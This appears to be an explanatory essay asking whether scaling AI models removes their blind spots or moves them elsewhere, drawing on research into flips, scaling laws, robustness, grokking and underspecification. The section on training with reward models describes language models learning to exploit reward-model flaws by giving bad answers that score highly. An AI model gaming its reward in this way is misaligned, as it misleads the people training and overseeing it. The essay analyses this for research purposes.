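# Does scaling AI models remove their blind spots or move them elsewhere?

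## What a blind spot is, and what it would mean to remove or move one

An AI model has a blind spot when it fails on a group of related inputs despite doing well on most inputs of the same general kind. For example, an image classifier might name the animal correctly in almost every photograph but miss most cows on a beach. People often find such inputs easy. Researchers have found blind spots in image recognition, in language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text) and in programs that play the board game Go better than any human. All of these systems have grown larger and more accurate over the past decade or so, but that doesn't mean their blind spots have disappeared. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes in total, but some of them may be mistakes its predecessor didn't make.

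### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A model's training distribution is the population its training examples come from, including how often each kind of input occurs. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike that population in content, style or combination. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate two cases. Under covariate shift, the input's appearance changes but the right answer doesn't, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given a cartoon. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model never learned. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no correct answer for an airplane, yet it may label the airplane with high confidence if the airplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an input is OOD.

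Blind spots and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs overlap but are not the same. Models answer many OOD inputs correctly, and some blind spots are within the training distribution, in its long tail of situations that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of cases.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a toy model of how a capable system comes to fail on easy inputs. Each input carries a core cue, which always determines the right answer, and a spurious cue, which agrees with the right answer in most of the training data, as a grassy background does with the label "cow". If the spurious cue is easier to pick up, training favours it, and the model does very well except on inputs where the two cues disagree. A person who uses the core cue sees nothing odd about those inputs.

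Zhao also proves a limit on what any learner can do. Suppose the training data never touch some region of possible inputs. Two worlds can then agree on every training example but have opposite right answers in that region. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same model, which must be wrong in that region in at least one of them. The proof holds for models of any size. It assumes that nothing ties the answers in the untouched region to the answers elsewhere, but in practice a great deal does, such as shared grammar or physics. Experiments have to show how well large models exploit those ties.

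### Average case and worst case

A model's failure set is all the inputs it answers wrongly. Average-case performance depends on how often typical inputs fall in that set, while worst-case performance depends on whether an adversary (a person or program that searches for failures) can find an input in it.

Average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. If a model fails on one in a million typical inputs, its average accuracy is 99.9999%, but someone who knows one failing input can make it fail every time. Shrinking the set of failures a hundredfold cuts the average error rate a hundredfold, but it helps against an adversary only to the extent that the remaining failures become harder to find. Any worst-case claim also needs a stated range of permitted inputs. Zhao notes that if the range is too wide, it includes cases where the right answer is arbitrary, and no model can succeed on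 those.

### Removed, persisting and new failures

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, an old model fails 100 and a new model fails 40, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4%. The old model also failed 30 of those 40 questions but answered the other 10 correctly. The upgrade therefore removed 70 failures, left 30 in place and introduced 10 new ones.

The same fall could have come about in other ways:

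| | The example | Removal only | Complete turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures removed | 70 | 60 | 100 |
| Failures persisting | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| New failures | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| New model's error rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Relocation means that new failures appear as old ones disappear, whether or not the total falls. The two models' error rates give only the difference between the number of failures removed and the number added (here 60), so distinguishing removal from relocation requires comparing the models question by question.

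Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They call a removed failure a positive flip and a new failure a negative flip. They tested two copies of the same network, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting values. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy alone was right on half of those images, swapping one for the other creates new failures on 5.2% of the test images with no change in accuracy. Replacing the much older and weaker AlexNet with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still produced new failures on about 3% of the images.

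Some turnover in failures comes from retraining alone, so any claim that scale moves failures around has to account for it. One way to measure turnover is to compare it with what chance would give. If the new model's 40 failures in the example were unrelated to the old model's, about 36 of them would be new, since the old model got 90% of the questions right. Only 10 are new, which is 28% of the number expected by chance. Yan and colleagues computed the same ratio and got 30% when they trained one architecture twice on ImageNet. By that standard, retraining the old model might produce as many new failures as the example shows. The new failures would be evidence about scale only if there were more of them than a retrained copy of the same model shows.

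Language models flip too. In an example from Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), the freely downloadable model Qwen 2.5 said the loudest animal on Earth was the "blue whale", which counted as correct on the test, but Qwen 3 said "howler monkey". Across the updates they studied, the old model's low confidence did not fully explain the flips, so new failures aren't confined to questions the old model barely got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found flips in a newer commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, when it replaced version 3.1 in grading how well documents match search queries. It agreed with human graders more often overall but misjudged 5.7% of the items version 3.1 had judged correctly.

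Published flip rates aren't always comparable, because papers divide new failures by different totals. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs, which gives 1% in the 1,000-question example, while Sheng and Lu divide by the inputs the old model got right, which gives 1.1%. The two rates differ more when the old model is weak. Flip rates can also include noise, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making each model always take its most probable next word.

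Even a clean count of flips doesn't measure blind spots, because it doesn't show whether the failures are related. Ten new failures suggest a blind spot if they all involve, say, counting letters, but they are ordinary errors if they are scattered over unrelated topics. A test also covers only the inputs its makers thought of, so a model could show no new failures on all 1,000 questions and still have acquired a large group of them on inputs the test doesn't include. An update can reduce a model's resistance to manipulated inputs as well as its accuracy on ordinary ones, so *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of a negative flip to robustness.

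### What scaling laws predict

The expectation that larger models will be better rests largely on scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average, over text it has not seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A common form of the law is

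L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where

- L is the loss;
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- D is the number of tokens in the training data;
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data;
- A and B are positive constants, fitted to the runs, that set how much loss comes from having too few parameters and too little data;
- a and b are positive exponents, also fitted, that set how fast those two parts shrink.

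If a were 0.3, to pick a value for illustration, ten times as many parameters would halve the A/N^a term and leave the others unchanged. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so a fixed computing budget has to be split between parameters and data. If a and b are equal, the best use of a budget 100 times larger is ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied such curves systematically for language models in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that many large models of the time had been trained on too little text, and that smaller models trained on more data reached a lower loss with the same computation. A model can therefore be trained at greater scale without having more parameters.

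The laws have held over wide ranges within families of similarly built models. But they reveal little about rare failures, because loss is an average that weights each group of inputs by its share of the text. If a group makes up one millionth of the text and the model's loss on it rises from 1 to 10, the overall loss rises by 0.000009, too little to notice on a falling curve. Inputs that never occur in the test text don't affect the measured loss at all.

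The same arithmetic limits common failures. Suppose the model's overall loss is 0.1 above E, the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. Then on a group that makes up a tenth of the text, the model's loss can be at most 1 above the best achievable for that group. For the one-in-a-million group the limit is 100,000, which is too high to matter in practice. As overall loss falls toward E, weaknesses on common text must therefore shrink, but those on rare text can shrink, persist or grow.

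Zhao describes one model of what produces the smooth loss curve. A network learns discrete skills, starting with the most frequently needed, and its loss is roughly the summed frequency of the skills it still lacks. The network may learn each skill abruptly even though the total loss falls smoothly. In this model, scaling removes failures, the most common first, and never adds new ones, but some rare failures always remain. The negative flips above are evidence that real upgrades also introduce failures.

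AI companies still treat loss as a central gauge of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should adopt perplexity, the exponential of the loss, as a shared measure, and he publishes OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, so these figures don't show how performance changed on unusual inputs of other kinds.

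### What changes from one model to the next

Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. A newer model usually differs from an older one in several other ways.

Algorithms are the training methods and the network's design. Better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. One of the training methods is reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

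Test-time reasoning is extra computation a model does while answering a problem. Its simplest form is to try several times and keep the best answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A model that is right 20% of the time therefore has an 89% chance of producing at least one right answer in ten attempts, though this helps only if something can recognise that answer. In a complete blind spot, p is zero, so repetition gains nothing. Longer reasoning may still help if it leads the model to a different method.

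In targeted repair, developers address a known weakness by training the model on inputs where it fails, or by adding a filter or a rule. When an adversary supplies the inputs, this training is called adversarial training. If a published failure disappears after such a repair, that provides evidence about the repair but very little evidence about the effect of scale.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attributes a large part of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). He wrote that more efficient training can make a model more capable with the same computation or less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A Japanese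 summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had equal loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect the gains from that later training.

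Comparing successive products is therefore not a clean test of scale. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer fails where 3.5 did, the scaling law probably doesn't explain the change, because the loss barely moved. A cleaner test is to train several sizes of one design on the same data with the same methods, then compare where they fail. Even this can't fully separate the effect of scale from that of algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so part of the gain comes from combining the algorithm with scale.

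### Three views, and the questions that divide them

Some researchers expect scale to remove blind spots, because larger models trained on more data learn the general rule instead of the shortcut. Others expect scale to move them, because each new model fails in places where its predecessors did not and where nobody has yet thought to test. Still others think blind spots shrink in ordinary use, but that an adversary who searches for them can still find them.

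All three camps can accept that average error has fallen. They part on five questions:

1. Do large models handle unfamiliar inputs, or has their training data come to include inputs that used to be unfamiliar?
2. Does size alone, without adversarial training, make a model harder to fool on purpose?
3. When developers patch a known weakness, does it close, or does an adversary find a variant that still works?
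4. Do larger models make new mistakes, or the same ones as other models?
5. Which published weaknesses have developers repaired, and which have lasted through several generations of models?

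## The view that scale removes blind spots

Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI observed in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that AI safety researchers have often assumed models will become hard to fool simply by becoming more capable. Gleave doubted this, though he granted that much of the weakness of existing models came from incompetence, which scale is good at reducing. The four arguments for the assumption concern the amount of data, the size of the network, the kind of solution that training finds, and how quickly a model learns from correction.

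### More data leaves fewer gaps

Models do well on inputs close to their training examples, and adding more examples leaves fewer inputs far from all of them. With enough data, models should therefore fail on few inputs.

More training data sharply reduces the chance that a model has never seen a situation that recurs. If a situation makes up a fraction q of the population that n training examples come from, the chance that no example contains it is (1 − q)^n, or roughly e^(−qn). For a one-in-a-million situation, that chance is 37% with a million examples and 0.005% with ten million. Today's language models train on trillions of tokens. The argument also fits the results of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which classifies sketches and cartoons with high accuracy.

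The amount of data needed to have a training example close to a new input grows exponentially with the number of ways inputs can vary. If they can vary in d independent ways, halving the typical distance to the nearest example takes about 2^d times as much data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite estimates that handwritten digits vary in slightly more than 10 ways and the photographs in ImageNet in about 40. Halving the distance would therefore take over a thousand times as much data for digits and about a trillion times as much for photographs.

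Since no dataset will grow that much, models have to handle new cases by recombining what they have learned. A model that has seen cows and beaches can handle a cow on a beach if it can put the two together. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested this ability in small transformers, the network design behind today's language models. They invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The networks trained on all 40,000 facts and on many two-step conclusions ("Barack's wife was born in 1964"), but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step example. The networks learned those facts but could not combine them, and accuracy on two-step questions built from them was still zero after two million training steps. More data with the same mix of facts and conclusions didn't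 help, and neither did a larger network.

More varied data does help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the experiment with a model that reuses the same parameters at every layer. It learned to combine the withheld facts after about a million training steps, or about 300,000 when they added training questions that used each withheld fact in both the first and the second reasoning step. So the coverage argument holds for data that adds new combinations, but someone has to know which combinations are missing or collect data widely enough to include them anyway.

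### Larger networks can be smoother

Some image classifiers change their answer when an adversary alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. That can happen only if a small change in the input can cause a large change in the model's output. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is 1, changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01, but if it is 100, the same change can shift the output by 1, which may be enough to change the label.

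Bubeck and Sellke prove that a small network which fits noisy data closely has to be steep. Their law of robustness is

Lip(f) ≥ c · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

where

- Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of the trained model f;
- n is the number of training examples;
- d is the number of dimensions of an input, such as the pixels in an image;
- p is the number of parameters;
- σ² is the noise level, the part of the variation in the answers that nothing in the input can predict;
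- ε is how far the model's mean squared error on the training examples lies below σ², so it reflects how much noise the model has memorised;
- c is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors.

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If we set c and ε/σ to 1 for simplicity, a network with one parameter per image has a Lipschitz constant of at least √784, or 28. Sixteen times as many parameters lower this bound to 7, and lowering it to 1 takes nd parameters, about 47 million.

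The proof uses isoperimetry, the property that a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Many high-dimensional distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, have this property. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

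Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a lower bound without it, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the approach to classifiers, whose output jumps from one label to another. Bubeck and Sellke also compare their law with practice, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In earlier experiments with adversarially trained digit classifiers, accuracy under attack rose sharply from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If digits vary in 15 to 150 independent ways, a network would need 1 to 10 million parameters under the law, which is roughly consistent with those results. For ImageNet, it would need 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. On this reading, robust image models didn't exist yet because nobody had built one large enough.

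However, under the law, size is necessary but not sufficient for smoothness. The law sets only a lower bound on steepness, so a network with plenty of parameters can still be far steeper than that bound. The digit experiments combined size with adversarial training, which directly pushes a network towards smoothness.

More data also offsets the effect of more parameters, because n is in the numerator. If a developer spends a larger budget on ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the floor stays where it was. The law covers only models that fit their training data more closely than the noise allows. A language model that sees most of its text about once doesn't fit it that closely, so the law doesn't apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level might avoid the law's conclusion.

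A smooth model can also be useless. To show that about nd parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with a gentle bump of the right height at each training example and zero everywhere else. It fits every example and resists small alterations, yet it outputs zero for any input at a distance of 1 or more from all the examples. Smoothness can remove failures near familiar inputs, but it doesn't determine how a model handles an unfamiliar one, such as a photo of a cow at the beach.

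### Training can find the rule itself

A model that had learned the rule behind its examples would have no blind spots on that task. Small networks sometimes learn the rule long after they have memorised the training examples. They fail on new inputs for a long time, then start answering them correctly. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37 because 150 is 37 past a full turn. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

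By then the network was doing trigonometry:

1. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It finds the angle of the sum from the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), adds up the results for the five values of k, and picks the c with the highest total.

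The cosine is 1 only if c is the right answer. For 100 + 50, the candidate 37 scores 1 at each k, for a total of 5 if all five count equally. The candidate 45 scores 0.998 at k = 14, but its total over all five is about 1.4. None of this depends on which pairs the network trained on, because the identities hold for every a and b. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies from the network's output, and it improved when they removed everything else.

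The network ends up with the circle method because training included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller parameter values. Weight decay favours this method because it compresses some 3,800 answers into a few waves, while memorising takes a table of them all. The network built the circle method gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, and accuracy jumped suddenly only when it then shed the memorised table. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

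Similarly, Humayun and colleagues found in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) that networks often begin to withstand inputs altered to fool them long after they have learned to handle ordinary ones. One network began to do so after about 10,000 training steps, and after 200,000 it was nearly as accurate on altered inputs as on ordinary ones. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same delay in Pythia 160M, a small language model, when the alterations are very small.

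If large models compress their training data in the same way, scale should replace patchy knowledge with rules. This can happen only if the task has a compact rule, the data makes that rule take less capacity to represent than the alternatives, and the solution that takes the least capacity is right everywhere. Clock arithmetic meets all three conditions, and researchers can check this because they know the rule. Zhao points out that for many large tasks, nobody knows the rule.

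Later experiments found limits even on small tasks. Grokking weakens as the task grows from adding two numbers to adding five, according to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024). In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks with too little data never grokked when trained from scratch, but did when they learned from a network that had already grokked. Wang and colleagues argue that the mix of data matters more than the amount. In their experiments, including more two-step conclusions per fact made memorising less efficient and grokking happen sooner, while adding more data of the same mix had no effect.

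Their explanation of why the networks failed on the withheld facts is the most awkward result for this argument. The network looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needs two copies of any fact that can come second. Training doesn't reward a second copy of a fact that never comes second, so the network doesn't store one. The most compact solution therefore has a gap, and the pressure towards compression preserves it. The networks did generalise to withheld facts on questions that compared two entities, where the lookups happen in parallel.

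Training data can also fit two rules equally well. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small transformers that learned to classify sequences of brackets. Their training examples fit both a rule that brackets must nest properly and a rule that they need only balance in number. The networks agreed on familiar inputs but gave different answers on unfamiliar ones. Only three followed the nesting rule completely, and deeper networks varied more in their behavior.

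Even the sudden rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a network has found the intended method. He and colleagues produced what they call fake grokking by adding training questions that used the withheld facts only in the second step. The accuracy curve looked like real grokking, but the network wasn't working out the intermediate entity ("Michelle") on the way to its answer. When they then taught it new facts, it memorised them but couldn't reason with them. Networks that had grokked properly did better, but they could use a new fact straight away only in the first step.

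### Better learners need fewer corrections

Gleave's post was mainly about using one model to help train another. In a common method, people rate a language model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model has blind spots, the language model tends to learn to give bad answers that score highly.

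A reply to the post argued that the process largely corrects itself. Once the language model starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, human raters see the bad answers and mark them down, and the reward model learns from those ratings. A less robust reward model just needs more rounds of this, so poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency, or needing many examples to learn something. Larger models need fewer examples, so robustness should become easier to achieve with scale.

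This works only if raters can recognise a bad answer, corrections come quickly enough, and each correction fixes many related failures at once. Gleave accepted the argument up to a point, but thought the number of corrections needed could vary enormously. Suppose an exploit has 20 features, each either present or absent, giving about a million variants. A model that learns which features matter might need a few dozen corrections, while one that learns each variant separately would need about a million. Gleave noted that adversarial training, which supplies such corrections deliberately, had left models vulnerable at any practical amount of computation, and he saw no reason why supplying them by accident should work better.

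In Wang and colleagues' experiments, larger networks needed fewer training steps but ended up with the same blind spot, so faster learning does not guarantee that a model learns what it was missing.

The reply's author also didn't expect a reward model without blind spots, only one that is right on average about the answers the current language model gives. The reward model can have any number of flaws elsewhere, as long as people catch each one when the language model reaches it. That seems a reasonable hope for a training process that people are watching. It is less reasonable for a released model, because an outside adversary who finds a failure has no reason to report it.

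### Closing a capability gap

Supporters of this view can also point to how fast models have closed gaps that looked lasting. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that Epoch suggested AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

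| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | corrected |

The scores on the original version come from Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025), Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*; the others come from henry. The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Leaked problems don't seem to explain it either. OpenAI has access to 28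 of the original problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld.

Closing a capability gap is not the same as removing a blind spot. A model has a capability gap when it fails at a whole kind of problem, and a blind spot when it fails at a pocket of problems within a kind it can mostly solve. In 2025 models had almost no blind spots in research mathematics, because they failed at nearly all of it. Only now that they solve most such problems does it make sense to ask which ones they still get wrong, and a few dozen problems, all chosen because experts find them hard, are a poor test for mistakes on easy ones. Not every remaining failure is a blind spot, either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that no person had solved, and it resolved 3% of them.

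FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a high score also doesn't show how a model got its answers. henry reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. A shortcut that gives the right answer on the test may give a wrong one elsewhere, so Pantone's remark is better evidence of a real method than the score is.

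It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from scale and how much from other changes between models. The amount of computation used for each answer matters a good deal. In a test by First Proof (2026) on ten research problems, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved nine for $1,888. The way a model is run can also matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the benchmark's standard set-up.

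Supporters fairly reply that once somebody describes a blind spot, it becomes another capability gap, and that those now close within a year or two, as several well-known mistakes of language models already have. But FrontierMath came with its problems already written and an automatic way to check the answers, whereas for a blind spot somebody first has to find the inputs that models fail on.

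## The view that scale moves blind spots elsewhere

Some researchers doubt that scale can remove blind spots. A model's answers to inputs that its training didn't cover depend partly on chance, and a larger model may fail on different inputs. In a discussion of Go programs, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that training against one known exploit might be "simply moving the vulnerability around, like squeezing a balloon". He was talking about repair, but this view expects the same of scale. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took a related position in a 2018 exchange quoted in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He expected networks trained on human labels to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but get the wrong answer, and he thought no feasible amount of computing power alone would remove them.

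The argument that scale moves blind spots elsewhere requires only that some failures always remain and that where they occur depends partly on chance. The comparison to a squeezed balloon, which keeps all its air, suggests that the total amount of failure never changes, but falling error rates rule that out.

### Why training leaves some answers open

The argument has four steps:

1. Training data are finite, so they include only some of the inputs that could occur.
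2. A model keeps a compressed summary of the data, because it has no room for all of it.
3. Many different summaries fit the data equally well, and they give different answers on inputs unlike the data.
4. Training lowers the average loss, so it puts most of its pressure on common inputs and very little on the rare ones that would tell these summaries apart.

If all four hold, every model of finite size has some inputs on which nothing in its training settled the answer.

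Models have to compress their training text heavily. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 10 billion parameters holds 4.5 gigabytes, while 10 trillion tokens of training text take up about 40 terabytes, nearly 9,000 times as much. In their experiments, models memorised training examples until they reached capacity, then began to generalise and memorised less. People who expect scale to remove blind spots also cite this pressure to compress, as the reason models find general rules. They disagree with people who expect scale to move blind spots about what the compression leaves out.

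A small example shows all four steps. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. An ordinary program first solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop once the puzzle was solved. The model learned to predict the next symbol in these sentences.

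The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it played exactly the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed the same way on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so checking for low confidence wouldn't have caught them.

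Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every training solution passed through a position one move from the end, but only at the end of a long game, never as a starting board. The training data therefore didn't require the model to treat such a position the same way in both cases.

More data of the same kind would help only slowly. A billion random boards would include a few hundred within 20 moves of the solution, and the model might learn from those. But they would almost certainly not include the solved board, which turns up about once in ten trillion boards. Adding easy boards on purpose would require much less extra data.

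### Models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the third step. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models can behave very differently on other inputs, and a developer can't use the ordinary test to choose between them.

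Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/T, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and T is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and T separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and T is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and T is 2. But in the standard model of epidemics, the first disease peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. A program that fits the early counts perfectly could forecast either, depending on the values it started from.

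The same thing happens with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. All the copies scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation between copies of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test. A copy's score on the ordinary test didn't predict its score on the pixelated images.

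Two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images on average, and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects shown in varied positions and settings. Part of that rise comes from how hard ObjectNet is. The copies labeled only 26% of its images correctly, and two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels.

Underspecification explains blind spots that move better than misleading cues do, because the mistakes it produces vary from one copy of a model to another. A misleading cue in the data, such as the grass behind most cows, pushes every copy towards the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues studied underspecification in a simplified network with random, untrained first-layer parameters. For any one such network, they could find a small shift in the inputs that tripled its error but hardly affected a second network with different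 random parameters. The second network is vulnerable to a different shift, so replacing the first with it removes one weakness and introduces another, with no change in ordinary accuracy.

Here the blind spots move because of retraining, not scale. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger classifier first trained on 300 million images. Its copies disagreed on 6% of ImageNet and 25% of ObjectNet, much less than the ResNet-50 copies. However, all the BiT copies shared that first round of training and differed only in the final stage, so they would probably have agreed more at any size.

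*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) studied small language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. It compared the predictions of five copies of each size, trained from different seeds. The copies came to agree on frequent tokens but ended up further apart on rare ones than they had been before training, as one would expect if common cases influence training most. Copies of the larger models became more similar again later in training, while copies of the smallest never did. If that trend continues well beyond 410 million parameters, random differences in training will matter less in large models.

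### The long tail never runs out

The model of discrete skills described earlier, in which networks learn the most frequently needed skills first, comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. It shows how much failure the fourth step should leave. They rank skills from the most to the least common and assume that the share of cases needing skill k is

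p_k ∝ k^−(1+a)

where

- p_k is the share of cases that need skill k;
- k is the skill's rank, with 1 the most common;
- a is a positive constant, and the smaller it is, the more of the total lies in rare skills.

Each case needs one skill, and a model learns a skill once its training data contain enough examples that use it, say t. With D training examples, skill k appears about D · p_k times. The model therefore learns every skill down to rank n, where D · p_n = t. Solving for n gives

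n ∝ (D/t)^(1/(1+a))

and the share of cases that need a skill the model hasn't learned is proportional to n^−a.

Suppose a is 0.5. Then 1,000 times as much data yields 1,000^(2/3), or 100, times as many learned skills, and the unlearned share falls by a factor of √100, or 10. If each skill takes ten examples, the figures are:

| Training examples | Skills learned | Cases that need an unlearned skill |
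| --- | --- | --- |
| 26,000 | 100 | 7.7% |
| 26 million | 10,000 | 0.77% |
| 26 billion | 1 million | 0.077% |

The last column keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because there is always a rarer skill. A larger network alone doesn't change this. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) generalises the model and finds that whichever of data, parameters and computation is scarcest sets the limit. Training several times on the same text doesn't help either, because repetition adds no new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes.

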